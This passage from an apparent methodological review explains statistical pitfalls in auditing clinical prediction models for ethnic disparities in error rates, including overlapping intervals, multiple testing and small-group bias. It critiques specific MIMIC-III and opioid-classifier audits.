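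The same problem arises with visits. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, predicted suicidal behaviour from structured records of 25.8 million mental health visits by 3.1 million people, about eight visits per person. They put all of each person's visits in either the training data or the test data. But they calculated confidence intervals by resampling visits rather than patients, explaining that they wanted to represent variation in the population of visits. Their intervals are probably too narrow for judging how the models would perform on new people, although with so many patients this matters little for the overall results. It matters more for small ethnic groups, in which a few people with many visits can account for a large share of the cases.

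### Overlapping intervals

The gap between two groups can be statistically significant even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can miss it. Suppose the FNR is 30% in one group and 42% in another, each with a margin of error of 7 points. The intervals, 23% to 37% and 35% to 49%, overlap. Each standard error is 0.07/1.96 = 0.036, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.036² + 0.036²) = 0.051 and z is 0.12/0.051, or about 2.4. The gap is therefore significant at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 points.

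Checking whether two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant gap. When the errors in the two estimates are independent, it is unlikely that one estimate is far too low and the other far too high, so the margin of error for the difference is smaller than the two separate margins added together. If both margins are equal, a gap becomes significant at the 5% level at about 1.4 times that margin, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches twice the margin. If the intervals do not overlap, the gap is significant at the 5% level.

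Chen and colleagues make this mistake in an appendix, where they take overlapping intervals as showing that FNRs do not differ between ethnic groups, except for Asian patients. The groups may have similar FNRs, but the overlap doesn't establish it. Calculating an interval for each difference would test this directly.

### What a non-significant gap leaves open

In the example with 14 of 21 deaths missed, the Newcombe interval ran from −5 to 33 points. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap that would rule the model out for clinical use, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not distinguish between the two.

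A test can miss a real gap when the subgroup is small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes, and the test detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling an undetected gap "unresolved" and reporting the subgroup's count, confidence interval and minimum detectable gap.

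When a group is too small, no result can be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a resolution limit and charts it for differences in how often a model gives each group a favourable decision. A similar limit applies to missed cases. If a model misses half of all deaths, an exact two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level for a group with fewer than six deaths, even if the model misses every one of them.

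Dividing patients by several characteristics at once soon makes groups too small for adequate statistical power. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, 75% of groups defined by one characteristic had adequate power for the paper's measure of disagreement between models, compared with 31% of groups defined by two characteristics and none defined by three.

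An equivalence test can provide evidence that a gap is small. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be clinically tolerable, and then tests the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. The model passes if the test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level in both directions, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. In the MIMIC-III example, the 90% interval for the FNR gap is plus or minus 18 points, so with a margin of 10 points the model could not pass even if the observed FNRs were identical. The interval for the FPR gap is plus or minus 4.5 points, so an observed gap of up to about 5 points would pass. Because a small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass but an ordinary test easier, the equivalence test gives a better incentive to a developer who has to show that a model is safe for every group.

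*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this approach to many groups at once. Its method certifies a group when the data show that the group's disparity is within a chosen tolerance, and it keeps the chance of even one false certificate below a set level, such as 5%. It can also bound the size of a disparity. For COMPAS, whose developer had pointed to similar PPVs, Cherian and Candès found with 90% confidence that the PPV was at least 1.87 points higher for Black than for white defendants.

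### Five groups, twenty tests

Five ethnic groups form ten pairs, and each pair has an FPR gap and an FNR gap, so a full comparison takes 20 tests. At the 5% level, an average of one test will be significant even if the model has no gaps. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests that share a group are correlated, so the exact figure differs, but it is still well above 5%.

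The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but greatly reduces power. The minimum detectable FNR gap between Asian and White patients in MIMIC-III would rise from 31 to 43 percentage points.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and reports every gap up to that rank. Suppose that five of the 20 p-values are below 0.05:

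| Rank | p-value | Limit (0.05 × rank/20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 |

An auditor who made no correction would report five gaps. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three and Bonferroni one.

Cherian and Candès use the stricter guarantee for certificates and the false discovery rate for warnings, because they consider a false warning less harmful than a false assurance. They applied the false discovery rate method to COMPAS, looking for combinations of race, sex and age whose FPR was more than 5 points above the average, and accepted that up to 10% of the warnings might be false. The method flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every other group under 25, which a comparison by race alone would have missed. Their proof that the correction works covers groups compared with a known common target.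 Comparing every pair of groups creates more complicated correlations, so the guarantee does not automatically apply.

### Why the largest gap is too large

Many papers report only the gap between the best and worst groups, and Zhang and colleagues report the largest gap for each group. These figures are too high on average, because chance has probably raised the highest observed rate and lowered the lowest.

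Chance alone can produce a large gap. The MIMIC-III test quarter would contain about 21 deaths among Asian patients, 21 among Hispanic patients, 63 among Black patients, 173 in the "Other" category and 616 among White patients. If the true FNR were 50% in all five groups, the highest and lowest observed FNRs would still differ by about 18 percentage points on average.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found in simulations that six summary measures of this kind, including the largest gap, its ratio version and the variance across groups, were all biased upward. The bias grows as groups get smaller, so a model that performs equally well for everyone can appear more unfair when ethnic categories are finer.

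For the variance, the bias has a simple form. With K groups whose estimates have standard errors σ₁ to σ_K,

expected observed variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/K.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. In the five-group example, that term alone corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 points between groups.

An ordinary bootstrap makes the problem worse. The observed rates contain chance variation and resampling adds a second layer, so the bootstrap values cluster around a figure that is too high. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, and none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. Subtracting the usual correction from each bootstrap sample did not help, because it removed only one layer. When they subtracted both layers, the intervals contained the true value in more than 99% of simulations. When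 the groups really did differ, the corrected intervals contained the true value in 93% to 95% of simulations, compared with 15% or less without correction. For a model that predicted income from census data, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate (one minus the FNR) between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

A signed gap between two groups that the auditor chose in advance doesn't have this bias. Taking the absolute value brings some of the bias back, because chance differences in either direction then count as positive.

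### Folds and repeated splits

To test for differences in overall error, Chen and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. This gave five error rates for each ethnic group. Using an analysis of variance, they rejected the hypothesis that all groups had the same error (p < 0.001). They also compared the groups in pairs with Tukey's range test, which measures each difference between averages against the variation from fold to fold and adjusts for the number of pairs.

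Cross-validation helps with small groups because it tests every patient once. All 83 Asian deaths count instead of 21, and the minimum detectable FNR gap between Asian and White patients would fall from 31 to about 16 percentage points. Cross-validation also captures some of the variation that comes from training on different patients, which a bootstrap of one test set leaves out because the model stays fixed. A hospital that has bought one finished model needs the bootstrap, while researchers comparing ways of building models need to know how much retraining changes the results.

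Tukey's test assumes that results are independent, but any two of the five models share three-quarters of their training patients. It also assumes that results vary equally in every group, which would be false for FNRs. Each fold contains about 17 Asian deaths and 490 White deaths, giving standard errors of 12 and 2 percentage points. The test would pool this variation into a single estimate, making the Asian results look more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues tested overall error, which has larger denominators, but the groups are just as unequal in size.

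Repeated random splits can be more misleading. Chen and colleagues averaged some of their results over 50 splits, each with 20% of patients held out. In one such split, the standard error of the Asian FNR would be about 12 points. Dividing by √50, as if the splits were 50 separate studies, gives 1.7 points. That is too small, because the splits all draw on the same 83 deaths, which cannot give a standard error much below 5.5 points. More splits reduce the variation due to the choice of split but add no patients. Neither method shows whether a gap would appear at another hospital.

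### Borrowing information across groups

Bayesian methods can give usable estimates for groups that are too small for the standard formulas. Ferrara and colleagues use a Wald test when both the group and the rest of the population have at least 30 people with each of the two possible decisions. Otherwise, they start from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, update it with the observed counts, and draw many values from the resulting distribution to form an interval. This works at any sample size, but the interval for a tiny group is still wide.

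Pooling goes further and uses the other groups as evidence. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate:

pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is the standard deviation of true rates between groups. For the group with 14 of 21 deaths missed, σ is about 11 points. If τ is 5 points and the overall FNR is 50%, the weight w on the group's own rate is 0.17, and the estimate of its FNR falls from 67% to 53%. If τ is 15 points, w is 0.65 and the estimate is 61%.

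The conclusion therefore depends heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate from five ethnic groups. Pooling reduces the error of the estimates on average, but it can hide a large gap when only one small group truly differs. An auditor who pools should also show the unpooled rates.

The approach is more convincing for combinations of characteristics, where there are many groups to learn from. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a hierarchical logistic regression gave more stable estimates than raw rates when the data were sparse. Herlihy and Dudík (2024) report in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* that their regression estimates performance in very small subgroups considerably more accurately than calculating each subgroup's rate separately. An estimate for older Hispanic women, for example, can draw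 on data about older patients, Hispanic patients and women, although this helps less when the whole ethnic group has only 21 deaths.

A better test can also detect differences that a weaker one would miss in the same data. *FairTree* (2026) tests for systematic differences in a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In simulations with 500 people, its test kept high power when the minority group made up only 20% of the sample. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles data to see what chance would produce, had low power throughout. However, a difference in loss does not show which of the two error rates differs.

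### One case and twelve cases

A percentage can hide a very small count, as a study of suicide risk shows. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used structured records, without notes, from 755,322 outpatient visits in Massachusetts. A suicide attempt followed within 90 days of 0.15% of visits. The researchers reported zero sensitivity for Black patients in some cases (an FNR of 100%) and described this as unfair treatment consistent with earlier research. They also reported that only one Black patient in the primary care data and twelve in the mental health data had an attempt.

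The test sets included 3,698 primary care visits and 6,105 mental health visits by Black patients, but sensitivity depends only on the cases.

A sensitivity of zero from one case is almost uninformative. The model that Josselyn and colleagues chose for primary care caught 44% of attempts overall, so it had a 56% chance of missing any single case even if it worked equally well for everyone. The Wilson interval for the false negative rate runs from 21% to 100%. They also applied the four-fifths rule, under which the lower group's sensitivity should be at least 80% of the higher group's. A model with 44% sensitivity in the comparison group fails that rule whether it misses the one Black patient's case (a ratio of zero) or catches it (a ratio of 0.44).

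If the model missed all twelve of a group's twelve cases, the Wilson interval for the FNR would be 76% to 100%. The model trained on primary care data and tested on mental health visits caught 57% of attempts overall, and a model with that sensitivity would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of missing all twelve if the cases were independent. They may not be, because the data count visits and several could belong to one person. The researchers also split the data by visit, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the overall sensitivity.

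A bootstrap interval doesn't show any uncertainty when a model misses every case. One of their models caught none of the 151 attempts in the primary care test set, and its bootstrap interval for sensitivity was 0.0 to 0.0, because every resample contained only misses. A Wilson interval would run from 0 to 2.5%. If the test set had contained only one attempt and the model had missed it, the bootstrap interval would still be 0.0 to 0.0, while the Wilson interval would run from 0 to 79%.

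Shortreed and colleagues were more cautious about the same problem. They had data on millions of visits, but too few Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients had died by suicide, so they did not calculate confidence intervals for suicide death predictions in these groups.

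## Audits of models trained on intensive care notes

Most of the early evidence on how errors differ between ethnic groups comes from two audits of notes from the Boston hospital. In 2018, Chen and colleagues tested a word-count model that predicted death in hospital. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested a BERT-type encoder on 57 outcomes. Newer models have since replaced both, and audits from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether the same gaps recur.

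### Predicting death from two days of notes

Chen and colleagues included only adults who stayed in intensive care for more than 48 hours. They gave their logistic regression only the words in the first 48 hours of notes, not the patient's ethnicity.

The main result was that overall error differed significantly between the five ethnic groups. The researchers calculated error from the predicted probabilities, so a survivor with a predicted risk of death of 30% counts as 0.3 of an error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error and "Other" patients the highest. White patients were by far the largest group but did not have the lowest error.

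Overall error can differ between groups even when neither error rate does, because

overall error = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where p is the group's base rate. With an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 5% in both groups, the overall error would be 9.6% for Hispanic patients, of whom 10.3% died, and 13.3% for "Other" patients, of whom 18.4% died. Base rates cannot explain everything, though. Black patients died about as often as Hispanic patients (10.9%), and Chen and colleagues report that the error in these two groups was very different.

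The appendix charts 95% intervals for each error rate separately, and most of them overlap. The exception is Asian patients, who had a low false negative rate and a high false positive rate, so the model missed fewer of their deaths and wrongly predicted death for more of their survivors. Using a single threshold for all groups produces this pattern when one group's scores tend to be high.

The evidence for this finding is weak, because the study included only 83 deaths among Asian patients and nobody had predicted beforehand that they would be the group that differed. The overlap among the other four groups also does not show that their error rates are equal, for the reason given in the section on statistical tests.

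It is also unclear whether the higher risk scores of Asian patients were wrong, which depends on calibration within the group. Chen and colleagues call the model well calibrated and cite Brier scores (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) of 0.06 to 0.11 across the groups. But the Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is in each group. A model that gave every patient their group's average risk would score 0.09 for Hispanic patients and 0.15 for "Other" patients, although it would be perfectly calibrated in both groups. The reported Brier scores therefore cannot show whether the model overstated the risk of Asian patients.

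### Errors among cancer patients

Chen and colleagues then looked for the kinds of patient for whom error differed most between groups. They used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same notes, to extract 50 topics. Each patient counted towards a topic in proportion to the topic's share of that patient's notes. The table gives overall error for three of the five topics where error varied most between groups.

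| Typical words | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass, cancer, metastatic, tumor | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 30.2% | 18.5% |
| lymphoma, bmt (bone marrow transplant), rash | 34.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| artery, carotid, aneurysm, clip | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 20.4% | 10.0% |

Among patients with the general cancer topic, error ranged from 12% to 30%. The order of the groups differed between cancer topics. Black patients had about twice the error of Hispanic patients in the general cancer topic, but well under half their error in the lymphoma topic. A model that was simply less accurate on one group's notes would not produce this reversal.

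Chance might explain the large differences between groups in these topics. If all 50 topics were equally common, each would cover the equivalent of about 12 Asian and 17 Hispanic patients, and a 20% test set would include only two or three from each group. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 random splits, but those splits reuse the same few patients. They also chose these topics because the differences were large. They intended the figures as a guide to where a hospital should collect better information, and the figures are best read that way.

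Across all patients, a larger training set reduced error in every group and narrowed some of the differences. For the cancer patients, Chen and colleagues recommended laboratory results and fuller histories rather than more notes, but they did not test whether these would narrow the gap.

### "Hurtful Words" and its 57 tasks

Zhang and colleagues set 57 tasks. One was again to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of notes. The other 56 were 28 disease tasks, each in two versions. Of the 28, 25 covered groups of diagnoses, such as shock or chronic kidney disease, and the other three covered "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease". In one version the model read all of a patient's notes, including the discharge summary, and in the other it read only the first nursing or physician note. The labels came from billing codes, which contain errors.

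The tasks varied in difficulty. The AUC was 0.94 for stroke and related conditions when the model had all the notes, but 0.56, barely better than chance, for one group of lung diseases when it had only the first. Discharge summaries often name the diagnosis, so the all-notes version tests whether the model can find a stated diagnosis more than whether it can predict one.

Zhang and colleagues applied one threshold per task to all patients and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test set to obtain a 95% interval for each gap. The table summarizes their results as the number of tasks with a significant gap. Each cell shows the count before correction for multiple testing on the left and the count after correction on the right.

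| Group | Higher FNR | Lower FNR | Higher FPR | Lower FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 10 → 7 | 2 → 2 |
| Black | 4 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 9 → 7 | 2 → 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 16 |
| Asian | 3 → 3 | 5 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| Other | 10 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 5 |

The Hispanic row is the most consistent. Wherever a gap was significant, the model missed a larger share of Hispanic patients who had the condition and falsely flagged a smaller share of those who did not. It also flagged a smaller share of all Hispanic patients in all 18 tasks where that share differed significantly. The "Other" row shows the same pattern.

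Zhang and colleagues did not report calibration by group, which a hospital would need to know to decide whether to lower the threshold for Hispanic patients. If Hispanic patients have fewer of these diseases recorded in billing data, a calibrated model will give them lower scores. The researchers suggest that Hispanic and Black patients use less health care, which could leave fewer entries in their records, but they did not test this.

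Black patients mostly had higher false positive and false negative rates. If both rates are higher in the same task, no change of threshold can fix both, because the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in that group. The published counts do not show whether both gaps occurred in the same tasks. The evidence is stronger for false positives, where the higher rate remained significant after correction in seven tasks, compared with two for false negatives. The model also flagged a larger share of Black patients in 13 of the 18 tasks where the share differed, which looks more like over-flagging than poor separation of sick from healthy patients.

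Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance gaps favour the majority group, but the evidence for this is weak for ethnicity. White patients had fewer missed cases in three tasks, though none of these differences remained significant after correction, and more false alarms in ten. The evidence is stronger for insurance, where Medicare patients had a significant sensitivity gap in 33 of the 57 tasks. But the insurance groups are much larger than most of the ethnic groups, so gaps of the same size are easier to detect.

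### How many of these gaps are chance?

With 57 tests at the 5% level, about three would be significant in each column pair even if the model had no gaps. The number expected by chance is probably higher, because Zhang and colleagues compared each group with whichever of the other four differed from it most. If the four comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would be significant in 19% of tasks, or about 11 of 57. That is an upper estimate, since the comparisons overlap and the largest gap is not always the most significant. The four or five significant FNR gaps for White and Black patients could still easily be due to chance.

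Taking the largest gap also means that one difference can appear in the table twice. If Hispanic and Black patients have the most different FPRs in a task, the same gap counts as a lower FPR in the Hispanic row and a higher FPR in the Black row, so the rows are not separate findings. The rows also don't show how Hispanic patients compare with White patients in particular, because the comparison group could be any of the four.

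The direction of the gaps is better evidence than their number. If the gaps were due to chance, some should go each way, but all 27 gaps for Hispanic patients are towards under-flagging. However, the same test patients appear in many of the tasks, so the 27 results are not independent.

Few of the patients were Hispanic or Asian. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, rebuilt the tasks with the same data pipeline. Their mortality test set had 84 Hispanic and 49 Asian patients, and their disease test set had 159 Hispanic and 95 Asian patients. At the overall death rate of 13%, about 11 of the Hispanic patients in the mortality test set would have died, so a false negative rate of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. A few unusual patients could also skew the results for several related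 diseases at once.

All seven Hispanic and all ten "Other" FNR gaps remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple testing. The correction does not account for the choice of the most different comparison group. The number of significant sensitivity gaps for Medicare patients rises from 33 to 35 after correction, although the method can only remove findings from a given set of p-values. The corrected and uncorrected counts must therefore come from different tests, and small changes between them mean little. The paper does not report the sizes of the ethnic gaps, so readers cannot tell whether a significant gap is 5 points or 40.

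Amir and colleagues found that the random seed is another source of variation. The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of the training cases, neither of which has any medical meaning. They ran each task with 1,000 pairs of seeds and kept the models whose validation AUC was within 0.01 of the best. A hospital would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another, but the differences in AUC between ethnic groups varied widely among them, most of all for the smaller groups.

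They also tried to pick seeds that gave both good overall performance and small gaps. This failed because, in most tasks, a model's gaps on validation patients predicted its gaps on test patients weakly or not at all. When they reduced every group to the size of the smallest, results for White patients varied about as much as those for minority patients. Much of the apparent difference in fairness between seeds therefore came from small samples.

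The bootstrap intervals in "Hurtful Words" hold each trained model fixed, so they leave out variation between training runs. A different seed could have changed which tasks showed a gap. Seed variation is a less likely explanation for the Hispanic pattern, because each task had its own classifier and random differences in training should have pushed the gaps in both directions. But all 57 classifiers shared one pretrained encoder, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat its training to see whether the pattern returned.

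### An attempt to remove the gaps

Zhang and colleagues also tested adversarial debiasing. While the encoder was learning from the notes, they trained a separate network to predict the patient's group from the encoder's summary of the text. Reversing that network's learning signal trained the encoder to make this prediction harder. They trained one version for each characteristic, including ethnicity, and then repeated the 57 tasks.

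The method did not reduce the gaps in missed cases, which the researchers considered a worse error than false alarms. Across the five ethnic groups, the number of significant sensitivity gaps after correction rose from 25 to 28. (The appendix table's "with" and "without correction" headings are swapped, as comparison with the paper's other results shows.) Hispanic patients had six such gaps, compared with seven before, and "Other" patients still had ten. The method did reduce some of the difference in false alarms. Specificity gaps fell from 45 to 31, mostly because those of Hispanic patients fell from 16 to 7.

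One reason is that the encoder trained to hide gender still retained information about it. A new classifier could recover the patient's gender from the encoder's output with an AUC of 0.87, down only slightly from 0.92.

A more basic problem is that an encoder that fully hid ethnicity would push the model towards flagging the same share of every group. If a disease is more common in one group, equal flagging is incompatible with accurate prediction and will usually make the error rates unequal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest debiasing later, when the classifier learns the outcome. Their method also failed to equalise flagging, as the number of tasks in which Black patients had a significantly different flagging rate rose from 14 to 24.

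### Later audits

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2018 experiment. The researchers also predicted death after 48 hours in MIMIC-III, but their neural network combined notes with vital signs and reached an AUC of 0.89. They did not report error rates. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity.

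| Group | Deaths in test set | Area | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 253 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Black | 24 | 0.45 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Hispanic | 8 | 0.77 | 0.43–0.99 |
| Asian | 9 | 0.56 | 0.26–0.94 |
| Other | 66 | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |

Roller and colleagues found that the model performed significantly better for White than for Black patients. This would fit the idea that notes are worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive when the patients are Black. However, the finding is borderline, because they tested for a difference in one direction only. Their intervals imply a p-value close to 0.05 for that one-sided test and about 0.10 for an ordinary two-sided one. The measure also tends to be lower when deaths are rarer, and a smaller share of Black patients died (9%, compared with 11% of White patients). The high figure for Hispanic patients is based on eight deaths.

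In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted type 2 diabetes from notes that staff had written before the diagnosis. They used the newer MIMIC-IV records and records from a second, unnamed US hospital. They compared four models, two of them neural networks that follow medical events over time and two built on small Llama language models. The best had an AUC of 0.67 on MIMIC-IV and 0.72 at the unnamed hospital.

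They report each group's sensitivity minus that of all other patients, and the same difference for the share of patients flagged. Their test sets contain equal numbers of patients with and without diabetes, matched on age, gender and race. In each racial group, then, the share flagged is roughly the average of the sensitivity and the FPR, which gives

FPR gap ≈ 2 × (gap in share flagged) − (gap in sensitivity).

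For Asian patients in MIMIC-IV, the best model's sensitivity was 37 percentage points lower and the share of patients it flagged was 34 points lower, which implies a false positive rate about 31 points lower. This is severe under-flagging, and two of the other three models had similar gaps. But the study gives no confidence intervals, and the whole test set had only 147 patients with diabetes. If ten of them were Asian, a 37-point gap would amount to about four people.

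The results for a language model also depended on what the prompt included, so an audit of such a model applies only to the prompt that the auditor used. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the patient's demographic details, its sensitivity in MIMIC-IV was 3 points lower for Black patients than for other patients. Without those details, it was 23 points lower. For Asian patients, sensitivity was 41 points higher with the details and 6 points higher without them.

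As a useful comparison, Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted death in intensive care from structured MIMIC-IV data, without notes. They retrained their model's last layers on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The retrained model missed 25% of deaths among White patients and 20% among Black patients, a difference well within chance because there were only 41 Black deaths. "Other" patients had an FPR of 28%, compared with 21% for White patients, and the model correctly predicted 109 of their 112 deaths in subgroups with at least five deaths.

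The table sets out the direction of the gaps in the audits that allow a comparison of error rates.

| Audit | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: death | No clear gap | No clear gap | Lower FNR, higher FPR | No clear gap |
| Zhang and colleagues: 57 tasks | Mostly higher FPR; higher FNR in a few tasks | Higher FNR, lower FPR | Mixed | Higher FNR, lower FPR |
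| Chaturvedi and colleagues: diabetes, MIMIC-IV | Higher FPR; lower FNR in three of four models | Mixed | Higher FNR, lower FPR | Excluded |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues: diabetes, unnamed hospital | Lower FNR, higher FPR | Lower FPR; higher FNR in two of four models | Excluded | Not reported |
| Noman and colleagues: death, no notes | No clear gap in FNR | Too few deaths | Too few deaths | Lower FNR, higher FPR |

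No group shows the same pattern in every audit. The under-flagging of Hispanic patients partly recurs at the unnamed hospital, where two models missed 8 or 9 percentage points more of their diabetes cases and the other two showed almost no difference. The finding that recurs most often is more false alarms for Black patients. "Hurtful Words" also found more missed cases among them, but the other audits that found more false alarms did not. The results for Asian and "Other" patients reverse from one audit to another.

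Some of this inconsistency is expected. A group can have a high recorded rate of diabetes and a low death rate, so a model may over-flag its members for diabetes and under-flag them for death. The studies' ethnic categories also differ, especially "Other", from which Zhang and colleagues removed patients of unknown ethnicity. It would be a mistake to assume that a gap found in one of these studies has the same direction for a different outcome.

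### The limits of one hospital's past records

Researchers can use existing hospital records to count a model's errors on thousands of patients without exposing anyone to its advice. The records are also useful for comparing models, because researchers can test every model on the same patients.

The first two audits, the seed experiment and the 2025 mortality study all use MIMIC-III, so they provide less evidence together than studies of separate datasets would. If Hispanic patients at this Boston hospital were unusual between 2001 and 2012, that would affect the results of every study. The studies also cannot show how a model would perform at a hospital with different staff, patients and note-writing style. Black patients were the largest group at the unnamed hospital in the diabetes study but a small minority in Boston, and models trained on each hospital's own notes produced different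 gaps.

The choice of patients also affects the measured FNR. Chen and colleagues excluded patients who stayed in intensive care for 48 hours or less, including those who died in that time. If patients from one group tend to arrive later in an illness and die sooner, the calculation omits many of their deaths.

Treatment affects the outcome, and this is the hardest limitation to overcome. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death for a patient who then survives because doctors recognized the danger and acted. The audit counts a false positive, although the warning was sound. If doctors treated one group more aggressively than another, more of that group's apparent false positives would be patients saved by treatment, and its FPR would be higher for reasons unrelated to how well the model interprets notes. Past records cannot distinguish these patients from the model's actual errors, because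 they contain only what happened under the care each patient received.

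## Audits of note-reading tools built for clinical use

The Boston audits tested experimental models, but a research team in Chicago audited a classifier it had built to help hospitals find inpatients who misuse opioids. The classifier missed about twice as large a share of cases among Black patients as among White patients. A later tool from the same team had almost no gap. Most tests of psychiatric models and large language models on clinical text have included too few minority patients to measure a gap well.

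### The opioid classifier

Hospitals rarely screen inpatients for opioid misuse, because questionnaires take staff time and patients may be reluctant to answer. But doctors often mention drug use in their admission notes. In *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tested a model that looks for signs of opioid misuse in such notes.

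The developers of the opioid misuse classifier had trained it on 63,301 notes from Loyola University Medical Center, near Chicago. Software first finds the medical terms in a note and replaces each with a code from a standard vocabulary. Synonyms share a code, but "heroin abuse" and "history of heroin abuse" have different ones. A convolutional neural network then slides small pattern detectors along the sequence of codes to estimate the probability of opioid misuse.

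The reference label differed between the two hospitals that supplied data. At Loyola, trained annotators read the charts of a sample chosen to include many patients with risk factors. At Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, nurses asked inpatients how often in the past year they had used an illegal drug, or a prescription drug for non-medical reasons. Patients who screened positive then took the Drug Abuse Screening Test, a ten-item questionnaire. A hospital stay counted as a case if the patient scored at least 2 and was misusing an opioid.

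| Group at Rush | Stays with opioid misuse | Stays without | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, non-Hispanic | 336 | 17,232 | 1.9% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 196 | 23,221 | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 28 | 3,061 | 0.9% |
| Other | 68 | 9,953 | 0.7% |

The classifier ranked patients at Rush very well (AUC 0.99), but its false negative rate depended heavily on the threshold. After Afshar and colleagues recalibrated the scores to the hospital's low base rate, it missed 14% of cases at a threshold of 0.35, 22% at 0.50 and 44% at 0.60.

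### Missed cases among Black patients

*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (Thompson et al., 2021) audited an opioid misuse classifier on 1,000 hospital records from Loyola and 53,974 from Rush. It compared false negative rates between Black, Hispanic, White and other patients, using bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals. The rate was 32% for Black patients and 17% for White patients.

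With 336 Black and 196 White cases at Rush, the Wilson intervals for these rates are 27% to 37% for Black cases and 12% to 23% for White cases, and the Newcombe interval for the 15-point gap is 7 to 22 points. The correct interval may be somewhat wider because the cases are hospital stays, not patients. The same gap would probably be less certain at Loyola, where the sample was much smaller.

At Rush, opioid misuse was more than twice as common in Black patients' stays as in White patients'. At a shared threshold, a group with a higher base rate usually has higher scores and fewer missed cases, so base rates would not explain a higher false negative rate for Black patients. Such a gap suggests that the scores were too low for Black patients, or that their notes recorded opioid misuse less clearly.

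The missed Black patients also had higher predicted risks of death and readmission than the missed White patients, and a higher predicted risk of death than the Black patients the classifier caught. Afshar and colleagues note that care teams often focus on the acute illness. When that illness is dangerous, staff may write less about drug use, which would leave the classifier little to find. But this doesn't explain why the missed Black patients were sicker than the missed White patients.

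Thompson and colleagues also examined which terms drove the predictions. They used a local surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the classifier for one patient at a time. Researchers typically build one by deleting terms from a patient's notes at random, recording how the predicted probability changes, and fitting a linear equation to the changes. Thompson and colleagues averaged the terms' weights within each racial group and found that "heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top terms in every group.

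The classifier therefore doesn't seem to have relied on different words in Black patients' notes. However, the gap could still come from missing documentation, because a term's weight measures its effect when it is present, not how often staff write "heroin" in the notes of patients who use it.

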